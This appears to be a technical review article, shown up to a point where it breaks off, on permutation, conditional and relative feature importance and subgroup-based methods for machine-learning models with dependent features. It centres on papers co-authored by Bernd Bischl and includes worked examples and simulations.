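# Bernd Bischl's work on feature importance and feature effects when features are dependent

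## Why shuffling one feature misleads when features are correlated

Feature importance measures score each input variable, or feature, of a prediction model by how much the model's accuracy depends on it. They are used to study models that are too complicated to read directly. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical user, a data scientist with 731 days of records from a bicycle rental scheme and 12 features such as temperature, season, humidity and day of the week. She trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts daily rentals well, and wants to know which features matter most. Two standard importance scores rank the features differently. One likely reason is that temperature, season and month carry much of the same information about a day. Statisticians call features that carry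 information about each other dependent; correlation is the simplest case.

Bernd Bischl, a statistician at LMU Munich, has co-authored a series of papers on what importance scores mean when features are dependent. Other people led the two central ones. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose which relationships between features to preserve while measuring importance. *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) computes importance and effects within subgroups of the data. According to the contribution statement in the 2021 revision of that preprint, Bischl contributed to conceptualization, review and editing, funding and supervision. His three co-authors worked on the methodology, Gunnar König and Christoph Molnar did the formal analysis and first draft, and Molnar alone wrote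 the software. Bischl is also the last author of *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a software paper that presents a package for computing these measures in the statistical language R.

### The measures

Leo Breiman introduced permutation feature importance (PFI) for random forests in 2001. The analyst takes a fitted model, shuffles one column of the data so that each row receives a value from some other row, and records how much the average error rises. Write $\hat f$ for the model, $Y$ for the target it predicts, $X_j$ for the feature of interest, $X_{-j}$ for all the other features, and $L$ for the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Then

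$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = E\left[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\right] - E\left[L(Y, \hat f(X_j, X_{-j}))\right],$$

where the replacement $\tilde X_j$ has the same overall distribution as $X_j$ but is independent of $Y$ and of every other feature. Nobody has to retrain anything, which explains much of the method's popularity.

Conditional feature importance (CFI) uses the same formula but draws the replacement $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features, $X_{-j}$. A day in January therefore gets a temperature that is plausible for January. Given the other features, the replacement contains no further information about $Y$.

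Importance has no direction. For that, analysts use the partial dependence plot (PDP), a curve of the average prediction as one feature takes each value in turn:

$$\mathrm{PDP}_j(x) = E\left[\hat f(x, X_{-j})\right].$$

A partial dependence plot (PDP) estimates each point on its curve by setting the feature to $x$ in every row and averaging the predictions. A conditional PDP, $E[\hat f(x, X_{-j}) \mid X_j = x]$, averages only over cases where the feature actually has that value.

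PFI and the ordinary PDP both pair values of $X_j$ with values of the other features that may never occur alongside them. Evaluating a model on such combinations is extrapolation. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

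### A curve above every possible prediction

The subgroup preprint has a small example in which one can work out by hand how shuffling misleads. The feature $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and $1 - x_1$, so their sum never exceeds 1. The model is $\hat f(x) = \exp(x_1 + x_2)$, so no real case can receive a prediction above $e \approx 2.72$.

The PDP for $x_1$ ignores the constraint. It combines each value of $x_1$ with the whole range of $x_2$, which gives

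$$\mathrm{PDP}_1(x) = e^{x}\, E\left[e^{X_2}\right] = e^{x} \int_0^1 \frac{e^t - 1}{t}\, dt \approx 1.318\, e^{x}.$$

This curve passes the ceiling of 2.72 at $x_1 = 0.72$ and reaches 3.58 at the right-hand edge. Over more than a quarter of the feature's range, the average prediction is higher than any prediction the model could make for a real case. The conditional PDP is $(e - e^x)/(1 - x)$, which climbs from 1.72 to 2.72 and never exceeds the ceiling. PFI has the same problem, since shuffling $x_1$ makes a quarter of the rows violate the constraint.

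Unlike the formula used here, which has a sensible value everywhere, a trained model can behave arbitrarily in regions where no data constrain its predictions. To test the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated a target as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two features. Features one to five all had a true weight of 1. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. With the correlation, PFI for the forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2, while linear regression still gave the correct order.

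They attribute the problem to how decision trees predict where they have no data. When two features are strongly correlated, the data lie along a diagonal, but the shuffled points fill the whole square. A tree has no observations in the empty corners, so its prediction there is a local average from one end of the diagonal or the other. If shuffling moves a point from the bottom left to the bottom right, many of the trees return values typical of the top right. The prediction changes sharply and the error rises, even when the shuffled feature has no influence on the target. More data removed this distortion when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the distortion shrank as the sample grew but was still present at 5,000 observations, the largest sample they tried.

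### Importance for features that have nothing to do with the target

Linear regression is not completely safe, although it looked safe in that experiment. Ewald and colleagues construct a case where $Y$ and $X_1$ are independent standard normal variables, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $\hat f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On unshuffled data the two terms cancel, so the model always predicts zero and its expected squared error is the variance of $Y$, which is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the terms from cancelling and triples the expected squared error to $\mathrm{Var}(Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2) = 3$. The PFI of $X_1$ is therefore 2, even though $X_1$ is unrelated to the target. Its CFI is zero, because $X_2$ determines $X_1$ exactly and the conditional replacement is always the original value.

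Ordinary fitting can produce something close to such a model. In a second experiment, Ewald and colleagues drew 10,000 observations in which $X_2$ was a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$ and neither was related to the target. They trained a linear model with interactions on 70% of them. The model had an $R^2$ of 0.997 on the test data, but it contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. That term had little effect on the training error because it is almost zero on every row. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the cancellation and adds about $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$ to a squared error of 0.01.

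This failure seems worth separating from the one in the forests. The forest's predictions in the empty corners are poor guesses, but the linear model doesn't have that problem. PFI accurately reflects its coefficients, which really are 0.36 and −0.36. The mistake comes when the analyst reads the score as a fact about the target. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance in the process that generated the data, and PFI can be right about the first but useless for the second.

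Conditional feature importance (CFI) has a better guarantee than permutation feature importance (PFI). Ewald and colleagues show that a nonzero CFI implies that the feature is informative about the target even when all the other features are known. A nonzero PFI implies an association with the target only if the feature is independent of the other features once the target is known, which is a strong assumption for real data.

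### Conditioning has its own trap

A second example from the subgroup preprint shows the opposite problem. The model is $\hat f(x) = x_1 - 0.1x_2 + x_3$. All three features are standard normal, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.978, and $x_3$ is independent of both.

If the loss is squared error and the model's prediction errors are unrelated to the features, the importance of a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ is $2\beta_j^2$ times a variance. PFI uses the feature's full variance, which is 1 here, while CFI uses the variance that remains when the other features are known. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, that remaining variance is $1 - 0.978^2 \approx 0.044$.

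| Feature | Coefficient | PFI | CFI | Slope of PDP | Slope of conditional PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 0.087 | 1 | 0.90 |
| $x_2$ | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0009 | −0.1 | 0.88 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The features $x_1$ and $x_3$ have the same coefficient and the same PFI, but the CFI of $x_1$ is less than a twentieth of $x_3$'s. An analyst who took CFI for a general measure of reliance would conclude that the model barely uses $x_1$. The conditional PDP of $x_2$ slopes upward even though raising $x_2$ lowers the prediction. This happens because cases with a high $x_2$ nearly always have a high $x_1$ too, and the curve mixes the two effects. Molnar and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias, the error of regressing on one variable while leaving out a correlated one.

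CFI can be close to zero for a feature on which the model depends heavily, while a conditional PDP can show an effect for a feature that the model does not use. For example, if the coefficient of $x_2$ were exactly zero, its conditional PDP would still have a slope of 0.98. This happens because the conditional PDP resamples the other features given the feature of interest, and the model does use those other features. CFI instead resamples the feature of interest given the others, which cannot change a prediction if the model ignores that feature.

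### Which error is worse

Hooker and Mentch want analysts to stop shuffling single features. They recommend conditional permutation, refitting the model without the feature, or training a simpler model to imitate the original. A 2021 revision, with Zhou as a third author, has a firmer title, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also call measures based on unrestricted permutation flawed, and they propose three replacements.

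Bischl and his co-authors are less categorical. König and colleagues agree that ignoring the dependence leads to extrapolation, but add that it also gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which they call "highly desirable" for purposes such as safety. A companion paper, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020), follows earlier work in distinguishing marginal measures such as PFI, which are true to the model but not to the data, from conditional measures, which give insight into associations in the data but are not true to the model. Molnar and colleagues write that extrapolation can even be the right choice for someone who wants to know how a model reacts outside the data it was trained on.

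This concession seems correct, and it matters in practice. Suppose a machine has two thermometers that always agreed during training, and one of them breaks. The forest now constantly receives combinations of readings that never occurred in training. Its predictions for them may be an accident of where the trees split, but the deployed forest will still make those predictions. CFI would not reveal this problem because it only uses plausible combinations.

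Zhu and Apley (2025) raise a different objection in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They accept that shuffling extrapolates, but they consider it just as concerning that conditional permutation underestimates the importance of correlated features. In a linear model with two features of correlation $\rho$, the conditional importance of each is proportional to $1 - \rho^2$, so it falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1, whatever the coefficients. An independent third feature with a much smaller coefficient can then outrank both. At the correlation of 0.978 used above, it would need a coefficient of only 0.21 to outrank a correlated feature with a coefficient of 1.

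Their alternative moves each observed case a short distance along the feature of interest, records the change in the prediction, and adds up these local effects across the feature's range. The importance score is the variance of the resulting curves. Short steps stay near the data, so the model extrapolates little. When the feature enters the model as a separate additive term, its score does not depend on its correlation with other features. In the three-feature example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ would both score 1.

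That repairs the underestimate, but it doesn't help when the model is $x_1 - x_2$ and the target is unrelated to both features, since each would again score 1. Zhu and Apley would not count this as a defect, because their stated aim is to describe how features affect the predictions of a given function, and they regard a bad function as a separate problem. Their measure is then a better-behaved alternative to PFI for being true to the model, and an analyst who wants to learn about bicycle rentals still needs something else.

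The defence of CFI is that it is meant to measure a feature's additional, unique contribution given all the others, not total reliance. Molnar and colleagues say in the subgroup preprint that it must be read this way, and that low scores for two strongly dependent features do not make them irrelevant to the model. Borgonovo and colleagues likewise describe restricted permutation as measuring the information in a feature that the other features cannot supply. On this reading, the factor $1 - \rho^2$ is not a bias, and 0.087 is correct because $x_1$ can contribute very little unique information when $x_2$ almost determines it.

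The reply is correct, and much of the disagreement is about what "importance" means, but it does not account for what the features contribute jointly. In the three-feature example, shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair, which keeps their relationship intact and involves no extrapolation, raises the squared error by 1.63. Their two CFI scores add up to 0.088, because nearly all of what the pair contributes belongs to neither feature uniquely and so appears in neither score. A CFI near zero is also ambiguous. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Conditional Feature Importance (CFI)* give two possible explanations, that the model may not use the feature or that the feature may duplicate what other features already provide. If duplication is the cause, the score does not show which of the other features is responsible. To find out, the analyst has to hold some of them fixed and release the rest, which relative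 feature importance allows.

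## Choosing which variables to hold fixed: relative feature importance

Before choosing which features to hold fixed, an analyst has to decide what they want to learn from the importance score. Ewald and colleagues distinguish three questions, using the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and wants to predict a disease. The doctor may want to know whether one biomarker is associated with the disease on its own, whether it adds information when all the others are known (if not, there is no need to measure it), or whether a particular set of other biomarkers can replace it.

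The answers can differ because a feature may be informative about $Y$ only in combination with others, or only on its own. Suppose $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips lands heads. Neither flip alone carries any information about $Y$, but together they determine it. Suppose instead that $Y$ equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$. Then $X_2$ is associated with $Y$ on its own but adds no information once $X_1$ is known. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can be used to answer more than one of the three questions, and they work out which measures suit each.

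| Is $X_j$ associated with $Y$... | Score from one fitted model | A nonzero score implies the association if... | Alternative that refits the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| on its own? | PFI | $X_j$ is independent of the other features given $Y$ | Compare a model using only $X_j$ with a constant prediction |
| given all other features? | CFI | (no condition) | Compare the full model with one trained without $X_j$ |
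| given a chosen set $G$? | RFI | $X_j$ is independent of the features outside $G$, given $G$ and $Y$ | Compare a model using $G$ and $X_j$ with one using only $G$ |

The refitting alternatives need no assumption about how the features depend on each other, but their models must predict as well as possible with the features they have. The condition for PFI requires more than independent features. In the coin-flip example, the two features are independent and neither is associated with $Y$ on its own, but PFI is nonzero for both because shuffling either one ruins a perfect model's predictions.

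### The definition

Relative feature importance (RFI) uses the same formula as PFI and CFI but replaces the feature differently. The analyst picks a conditioning set $G$, which can contain any variables except the target. $\mathrm{RFI}_j^G$ denotes the resulting score, and $X_R$ denotes the features that are neither $X_j$ nor in $G$. König and colleagues require the replacement $\tilde X_j^G$ to have the same distribution given $X_G$ as the real feature, and to be independent of $Y$ and of $X_R$ given $X_G$.

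These requirements are the same as those of PFI when $G$ is empty, and the same as those of CFI when $G$ contains all the other features, which leaves $X_R$ empty. König and colleagues note that earlier work had already suggested conditioning on subsets. They contribute an analysis of what such scores mean and also allow $G$ to include variables that the model was not trained on.

### What a nonzero score implies

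Their Theorem 1 concerns a single score. If $\mathrm{RFI}_j^G$ is nonzero, two statements hold:

- In the data, $X_j$ depends on the pair $(Y, X_R)$ given $X_G$.
- In the model, the prediction depends on the value of $X_j$ when the other features stay fixed, at least over the values that the replacement can take.

The proof shows that the score is zero if either statement fails. If $X_j$ is independent of $(Y, X_R)$ given $X_G$, replacing it with a new draw from its distribution given $X_G$ produces rows with the same joint distribution as the real ones, so a fixed model has the same expected loss on both. If changing $X_j$ doesn't change the prediction, the replacement doesn't change the loss either.

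The statement about the data is weaker than an analyst would like because it concerns the pair $(Y, X_R)$, not $Y$ alone. König and colleagues show that it holds exactly when $X_j$ is informative about $Y$ given $X_G$, or $X_j$ depends on the remaining features given $X_G$ and $Y$, or both. In the second case, the score can be nonzero merely because the replacement broke a link between features. This happens with the model $x_1 - x_2$ from the previous section, where the two features are identical and unrelated to the target. Adding an unrelated third variable to $G$ would leave the score at 2. This possibility disappears only when $G$ contains all the other features.

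Theorem 2 covers adding a set of variables $N$ to $G$. If $\mathrm{RFI}_j^G$ and $\mathrm{RFI}_j^{G \cup N}$ differ, then $X_j$ depends on $X_N$ given $X_G$. The proof again assumes the opposite. If $X_j$ is independent of $X_N$ given $X_G$, its distribution given $X_G$ is the same as its distribution given both sets, so the two kinds of replacement are interchangeable and the losses are equal. This theorem is the more useful one for finding which features are responsible for an overlap, since an analyst can add variables one at a time and see when the score changes.

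### Estimating it with knockoffs

The distribution of $X_j$ given $X_G$ is unknown in practice, so the analyst needs a way to sample from it. König and colleagues used knockoffs, which statisticians originally developed to select variables while limiting the share of false discoveries. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features. Under the definition in *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the target given the real features.

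Estimation then takes four steps:

1. Fit the prediction model and the knockoff sampler on the training data.
2. In each row of the test data, replace $X_j$ with a value drawn from the sampler given that row's $X_G$.
3. Subtract the loss on the original row from the loss on the altered row, and average the differences over all rows.
4. Apply a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

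For small samples, they suggest Fisher's exact test instead of the t-test. Both tests treat the model and the sampler as fixed, so they account only for the randomness of the test data. A significant result means that this model, with this sampler, has a positive score. Neither test checks whether the feature and the target are conditionally independent, which König and colleagues describe as provably hard to test.

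### Looking for the hidden influence of a protected attribute

Their first simulation concerns an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on a protected attribute such as age or sex. A model trained without the attribute may still rely on it by reconstructing it from other features.

In the simulation, $X_1$ is the protected attribute. It influences $Y$ along two paths, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ and $X_1 \to X_4 \to Y$. Every arrow is a linear effect with coefficient 1. The noise has standard deviation 1 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$, 0.3 for $X_3$ and 0.5 for $Y$. König and colleagues drew 100,000 observations, held out 10% for testing, and fitted a linear regression. The fitted model was almost exactly $x_3 + x_4$.

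The importance of $X_1$ is zero for every choice of $G$ by Theorem 1, because the model gives $X_1$ no weight and replacing it can't change a prediction. But the equations imply that $X_1$ accounts for 66% of the variance of the predictions. An auditor who looked only at the importance score of $X_1$ itself would miss this dependence entirely.

The influence shows up in the scores of the features that the model does use. For this model, a feature's RFI is exactly twice the variance that remains in the feature once $X_G$ is known. The table compares these calculated values with the estimates that König and colleagues showed in a conference talk in January 2021.

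| Conditioning set | $X_3$, calculated | $X_3$, estimated | $X_4$, calculated | $X_4$, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (PFI) | 4.18 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| $X_1$ | 2.18 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $X_2$ | 0.18 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.18 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| All other features (CFI) | 0.18 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Adding $X_1$ to the empty set roughly halves both scores. By Theorem 2, both features therefore carry information about the protected attribute.

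If $X_2$ is a legitimate criterion, such as a relevant qualification, the auditor may accept any influence that passes through it. König and colleagues handle this case by starting from $G = \{X_2\}$ and then adding $X_1$. The score of $X_3$ stays at 0.18 because $X_3$ is connected to $X_1$ only through $X_2$. The score of $X_4$ falls from 3 to 2, so $X_4$ carries information about the attribute that $X_2$ doesn't explain, and the auditor knows to examine $X_4$.

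However, the theorem is about dependence, and the word "influence" can suggest a causal effect. Adding $X_2$ to the conditioning set also lowers the score of $X_4$ from 4 to 3, although $X_2$ has no effect on $X_4$ and the two only share a cause.

A drop also doesn't prove that the predictions depend on the attribute. If the target in the simulation is instead $X_3 - X_4$ plus noise, the fitted model becomes $x_3 - x_4$. The contribution of $X_1$ cancels, so the predictions are independent of it, but the score of $X_3$ still falls from 4.18 to 2.18 once $G$ contains $X_1$. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions differ between groups would do better to compare the predictions directly. RFI is more useful afterwards, for finding which features account for the difference.

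The auditor's standard of fairness also matters. Raskutti and colleagues describe common fairness criteria as different ways for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. Individual fairness, in their formulation, requires that a prediction not change when the attribute alone changes slightly. The model $x_3 + x_4$ fails demographic parity but passes this form of individual fairness, and the attribute's own RFI of zero reflects only individual fairness.

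The estimates in the table support the same conclusions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the calculated values, but several are much lower, and the CFI of $X_4$ is too low by a factor of ten. The knockoffs are a likely cause. A knockoff is by definition independent of $Y$ given all the real features, including $X_j$ itself, but RFI requires independence given $X_G$ alone. A valid knockoff may therefore still be correlated with the value it replaces. If that correlation is $\rho$ after accounting for $G$, the score in this simulation is multiplied by $1 - \rho$, so a $\rho$ of about 0.9 would explain the CFI of $X_4$. In their R package, Burk and colleagues allow knockoffs only for CFI and use other samplers for RFI.

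### A variable the model never saw

In the second simulation, $G$ includes a variable that was not available in training. König and colleagues imagine that the developers left it out because it seemed irrelevant or needed more processing, and that an auditor has since obtained it.

The unobserved variable $C$ affects $X_2$, $X_3$ and $Y$. $Y$ also depends directly on $X_1$ and $X_2$, but $X_3$ has no effect on it. All coefficients are again 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1 for $C$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.5 for $X_3$ and $Y$. A linear regression on the three features gives $1.0x_1 + 1.17x_2 + 0.67x_3$. These weights can be explained by $X_2$ and $X_3$ serving as proxies for $C$. The best linear estimate of $C$ is $\frac{1}{6}X_2 + \frac{2}{3}X_3$, which adds 0.17 to the true coefficient of $X_2$ and gives $X_3$ a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.

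| Feature | Empty $G$, calculated | Given $C$, calculated | Empty $G$, estimated | Given $C$, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| $X_2$ | 5.44 | 2.33 | 4.12 | 1.79 |
| $X_3$ | 1.11 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.01 |

The score of $X_1$ does not change, as Theorem 2 requires for a feature that is independent of $C$. The score of $X_2$ falls by more than half but stays positive because of its direct effect. The score of $X_3$ vanishes, even though the model gives it a weight of 0.67. $X_3$ helps the model only as a noisy measurement of $C$, so a new measurement of the same $C$ works just as well on average. In the t-test on the first of 30 runs, the score of $X_3$ given $C$ was the only one that did not differ significantly from zero at the 1% level.

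This seems to be the strongest case for RFI. PFI and CFI cannot separate $X_2$ from $X_3$ in this way, because both features are useful to a model without access to $C$, and a $G$ chosen only from the model's own features cannot include $C$, the variable that explains the difference.

### When the score is zero

Both theorems allow conclusions to be drawn from a nonzero score or change. König and colleagues warn against reading a zero as independence, because the model may have missed a relationship or capturing it may not reduce the loss. Ewald and colleagues give an example of the second problem, in which $X_2$ determines the mean of $Y$ and $X_1$ affects only the spread around that mean. The best prediction under squared error is $x_2$ regardless of $X_1$, so $X_1$ has zero importance for every conditioning set.

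RFI can also be zero despite an association that affects the average. In the audit simulation, $X_1$ is associated with $Y$ given $X_2$ through $X_4$, but the RFI of $X_1$ given $X_2$ is zero because the model gets the same information directly from $X_4$. Refitting does detect the association. The best model using only $X_2$ has a squared error of 1.84, and adding $X_1$ lowers this to 1.34, again by calculation. A doctor who asks whether one set of biomarkers can replace another needs this comparison, and a zero RFI from a model trained on all the features would be a poor reason to drop a test.

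### Does shuffling measure association on its own?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, dispute the first row of Ewald and colleagues' scheme. They argue that PFI, although it is called a marginal measure, reflects association given all the other features.

They start from the ideal predictor, the true average of $Y$ given all features, and treat a trained model as an estimate of it. If $X_j$ adds nothing to the other features, the ideal predictor doesn't use it, and shuffling it has no effect. Otherwise, the ideal prediction changes with $X_j$, and shuffling raises the error. For this second case, they assume that $Y$ is the ideal prediction plus independent noise and that no feature is an exact function of the others. Under these assumptions, PFI is zero exactly when CFI is.

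Reyero Lobo and colleagues give two counterexamples to reading PFI as a measure of marginal association. A feature that is merely correlated with the real cause of $Y$ is associated with $Y$ but has a PFI of zero. And if $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips and $X_2$ records whether they differ, $X_1$ has no association with $Y$ on its own but has a positive PFI, because the two features together determine $Y$. They also revisit the bicycle rental data, where Ewald and colleagues had warned that the features ranked highest by PFI might not be associated with rentals, only with other features that are. In the new experiment, the year had no importance according to PFI and the conditional measures, but it had some according to a model trained on the year alone.

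This argument looks right for the ideal predictor, and it also applies to RFI for any $G$ that contains only features of the model. The choice of $G$ changes the size of a score but not whether it is zero. RFI would then be unsuited to answering the third question in the table, whether $X_j$ is associated with $Y$ given $G$, except under the extra conditions listed there. Comparing one feature's scores across different sets would still be meaningful, because Theorem 2 holds for any fixed model.

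In practice, however, analysts have a fitted model rather than the ideal one. The regression with two cancelling terms in the previous section was nearly perfect and still gave a positive PFI to two irrelevant features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat such cases as estimation errors, which they expect to shrink as the model approaches the ideal. Their approach worked well with 5,000 observations in their main simulation, where neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.6. They acknowledge that they know of no fully valid test for PFI, and that a plain t-test produces too many false positives, particularly when correlation is high. A t-test on a fixed model can be correct about that model and still lead to a false discovery about the data.

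Raskutti and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They ask what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant under each method, and in their simulations they group PFI with the methods that describe how a prediction function reacts to its inputs. On this reading, PFI measures neither kind of association, and it is informative about the data only to the extent that the model matches the process that generated them. Even a perfect model isn't enough in one of their examples, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical and the model predicts $Y$ perfectly as $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$. The function uses both features, although either could be dropped. With standard normal features and squared error, each has a PFI of 0.5 and a CFI of zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but near-copies are common in real data.

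This functional reading fits Theorem 1 best, since the theorem's claim about the model holds for any conditioning set and any fitted model, however poor. But none of these scores can show how changing a feature would affect the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature at the start of a causal chain becomes irrelevant for prediction once the analyst has measured the features further along, although changing it would still change the outcome. The protected attribute $X_1$ in the audit simulation is such a feature. Raising it by one unit raises $Y$ by two on average, but its RFI is zero whatever the auditor holds fixed.

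## Computing importance and effects within subgroups

CFI and RFI both need replacement values that fit the rest of the row. Knockoffs provide such values but don't show which other features influenced them. Molnar and colleagues proposed a more transparent procedure, published in its final form in January 2023. The analyst divides the data into subgroups in which the feature of interest no longer depends on the other features, then shuffles that feature only within each subgroup. If temperature depends on the other features only through the season, moving a temperature from one winter day to another doesn't create an unrealistic row.

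In an example adapted from theirs, $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1. When $x_2$ is below 0.5, $x_1$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and otherwise it is normal with mean 4 and variance 4. Shuffling $x_1$ across all rows gives some rows with $x_2$ below 0.5 an $x_1$ value such as 6, which practically never occurs there. Shuffling separately on each side of 0.5 avoids this, because $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$ within each half.

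Suppose the model is $\hat f(x) = x_1$ and its errors are unrelated to the features. Importance under squared error is then twice the variance of the shuffled values. The total variance of $x_1$ is 6.5, so the PFI is 13. The subgroup scores are 2 and 8. Their average is the CFI, 5, but the separate scores also show that $x_1$ matters four times as much in one half of the data as in the other.

### The algorithm

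In practice the analyst doesn't know the right subgroups and has to find them with a decision tree. The algorithm for conditional subgroup permutation feature importance (cs-PFI) has four steps:

1. On the training data, train a tree that predicts $X_j$ from all the other features. The target $Y$ plays no part.
2. Pass every row of the test data down the tree. The rows that end in the same leaf form a subgroup.
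3. In each subgroup $k$, compute the model's average loss, shuffle $X_j$ among the subgroup's rows, and compute the average loss again. Repeat the shuffling several times. The average rise is the subgroup's score, $\text{cs-PFI}_j^k$.
4. Average the subgroup scores, weighting each by its number of test rows $n_k$:

$$\text{cs-PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k n_k\, \text{cs-PFI}_j^k.$$

This takes as many model predictions as PFI and also requires fitting one tree per feature. An older method for random forests, by Strobl and colleagues (2008), also shuffles within leaves, but it uses the forest's own trees. Those trees predict $Y$, so their splits may not capture what determines $X_j$.

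The weighted average equals CFI if the grouping is perfect. Write $G_j$ for the leaf that a row falls into. A perfect grouping makes $X_j$ independent of $X_{-j}$ given $G_j$. Since the tree assigns the leaf from $X_{-j}$ alone, anyone who knows $X_{-j}$ also knows the leaf. Hence

$$P(X_j \mid X_{-j}) = P(X_j \mid X_{-j}, G_j) = P(X_j \mid G_j).$$

The first equality holds for any tree, and the second is the assumption of a perfect grouping. Shuffling within a leaf draws from the distribution on the right, which is therefore the one CFI requires. CFI averages the rise in loss over all rows, and sorting the rows by leaf first doesn't change the average.

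Perfect groupings exist when the other features are categorical, or when the distribution of $X_j$ changes only at particular thresholds of the other features. The same procedure can estimate RFI if the tree is allowed to split only on the variables in $G$. In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) consider it a drawback that the analyst must find new subgroups for every conditioning set. This seems minor, since each set needs only a single small tree.

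### Which tree, and how deep

Molnar and colleagues tried two kinds of tree. Classification and regression trees (CART), the standard kind, choose the splits that most reduce the variance of a numerical target within the resulting groups. This finds groups with different means, but CART has no basis for splitting when the target is a feature whose spread changes while its mean stays the same.

Transformation trees, which come from Hothorn and Zeileis (2017), in *Transformation Forests*, compare whole distributions. They describe the distribution of the target, here $X_j$, as

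$$P(X_j \le x) = F_Z(h(x)),$$

where $F_Z$ is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal, and $h$ is an increasing function with adjustable parameters. The algorithm first fits one distribution to all the rows. It then computes each row's score, the direction in which that row would pull the parameters, and tests whether the scores are related to any of the other features. If they are, it splits on the feature with the most significant association and repeats the procedure in both halves. With a straight line for $h$ and a normal $F_Z$, the tree can detect changes in mean and variance. More flexible functions also allow it to detect changes in shape, and Molnar and colleagues used polynomials of degree five.

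Hothorn and Zeileis illustrate the difference with 10,000 observations whose variance jumps when a predictor passes 0.5 but whose mean stays constant. They added ten irrelevant predictors and fitted a forest with mean-based splits. The split at 0.5 was unimportant in that forest, and its estimates of the 10% and 90% quantiles were poor. Transformation trees and forests recovered the distributions much more precisely.

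How much this matters for importance depends on the model. If both halves of the earlier example had mean 0, CART would leave all the rows in one group. For the model $\hat f(x) = x_1$, the overall score would still be correct, because twice the average variance is 5 with or without the split. But the analyst would not get the separate scores of 2 and 8, and shuffling would still give some rows values that are too extreme for them. The overall score would be wrong for a model such as $x_1 x_2$, in which the effect of $x_1$ depends on the feature that changes its spread.

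Burk and colleagues include a related type, conditional inference trees, among the samplers in their R package and recommend it as an option for data with both numerical and categorical features.

Deeper trees bring the feature closer to independence within each leaf, but they leave fewer rows to shuffle and produce subgroups that are harder to describe. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, each defined by at most two conditions, while depth 3 allows eight leaves. Molnar and colleagues consider eight effect curves too many for one plot. By default, they also require at least 30 observations in a node, but these are training observations, and the shuffling uses test data. With a 70/30 train/test split, a leaf of the minimum size would have about 13 test rows.

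### What happens when the tree splits too much

Molnar and colleagues use Theorem 1 of the paper to argue that unnecessary splits do little harm. According to the theorem, if $X_j$ is independent of the other features, each subgroup score has the same expectation as PFI and $n/n_k$ times its variance. The score for a subgroup with a quarter of the rows would thus have four times the variance, or twice the standard error. They conclude that once $X_j$ is independent of the other features within a leaf, further splits on noise don't change the expected score.

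For individual subgroups, however, the theorem seems to need another condition. The proof averages over the full distribution of $X_{-j}$, as if the rows in a subgroup were a random sample, but a tree selects them by their values of $X_{-j}$. Let $x_1$ be standard normal, let $x_2$ be an independent coin flip with values 0 and 1, and let the model be $\hat f(x) = x_1 x_2$ with errors unrelated to the features. The PFI of $x_1$ under squared error is 1. If the tree splits on $x_2$, the subgroup scores are 0 and 2, and neither matches the expected value that the theorem gives.

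Their weighted average is still 1, so such splits don't change the overall score. The subgroup scores match PFI only if the rows are a random sample or the importance of $x_1$ doesn't vary with the features that define the subgroups. Different scores in two leaves therefore don't prove that the feature depends on the splitting variable, since the model may use the feature differently in each leaf.

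### Effect curves for each subgroup

The conditional subgroup PDP (cs-PDP) applies the ordinary PDP formula to the rows of one leaf:

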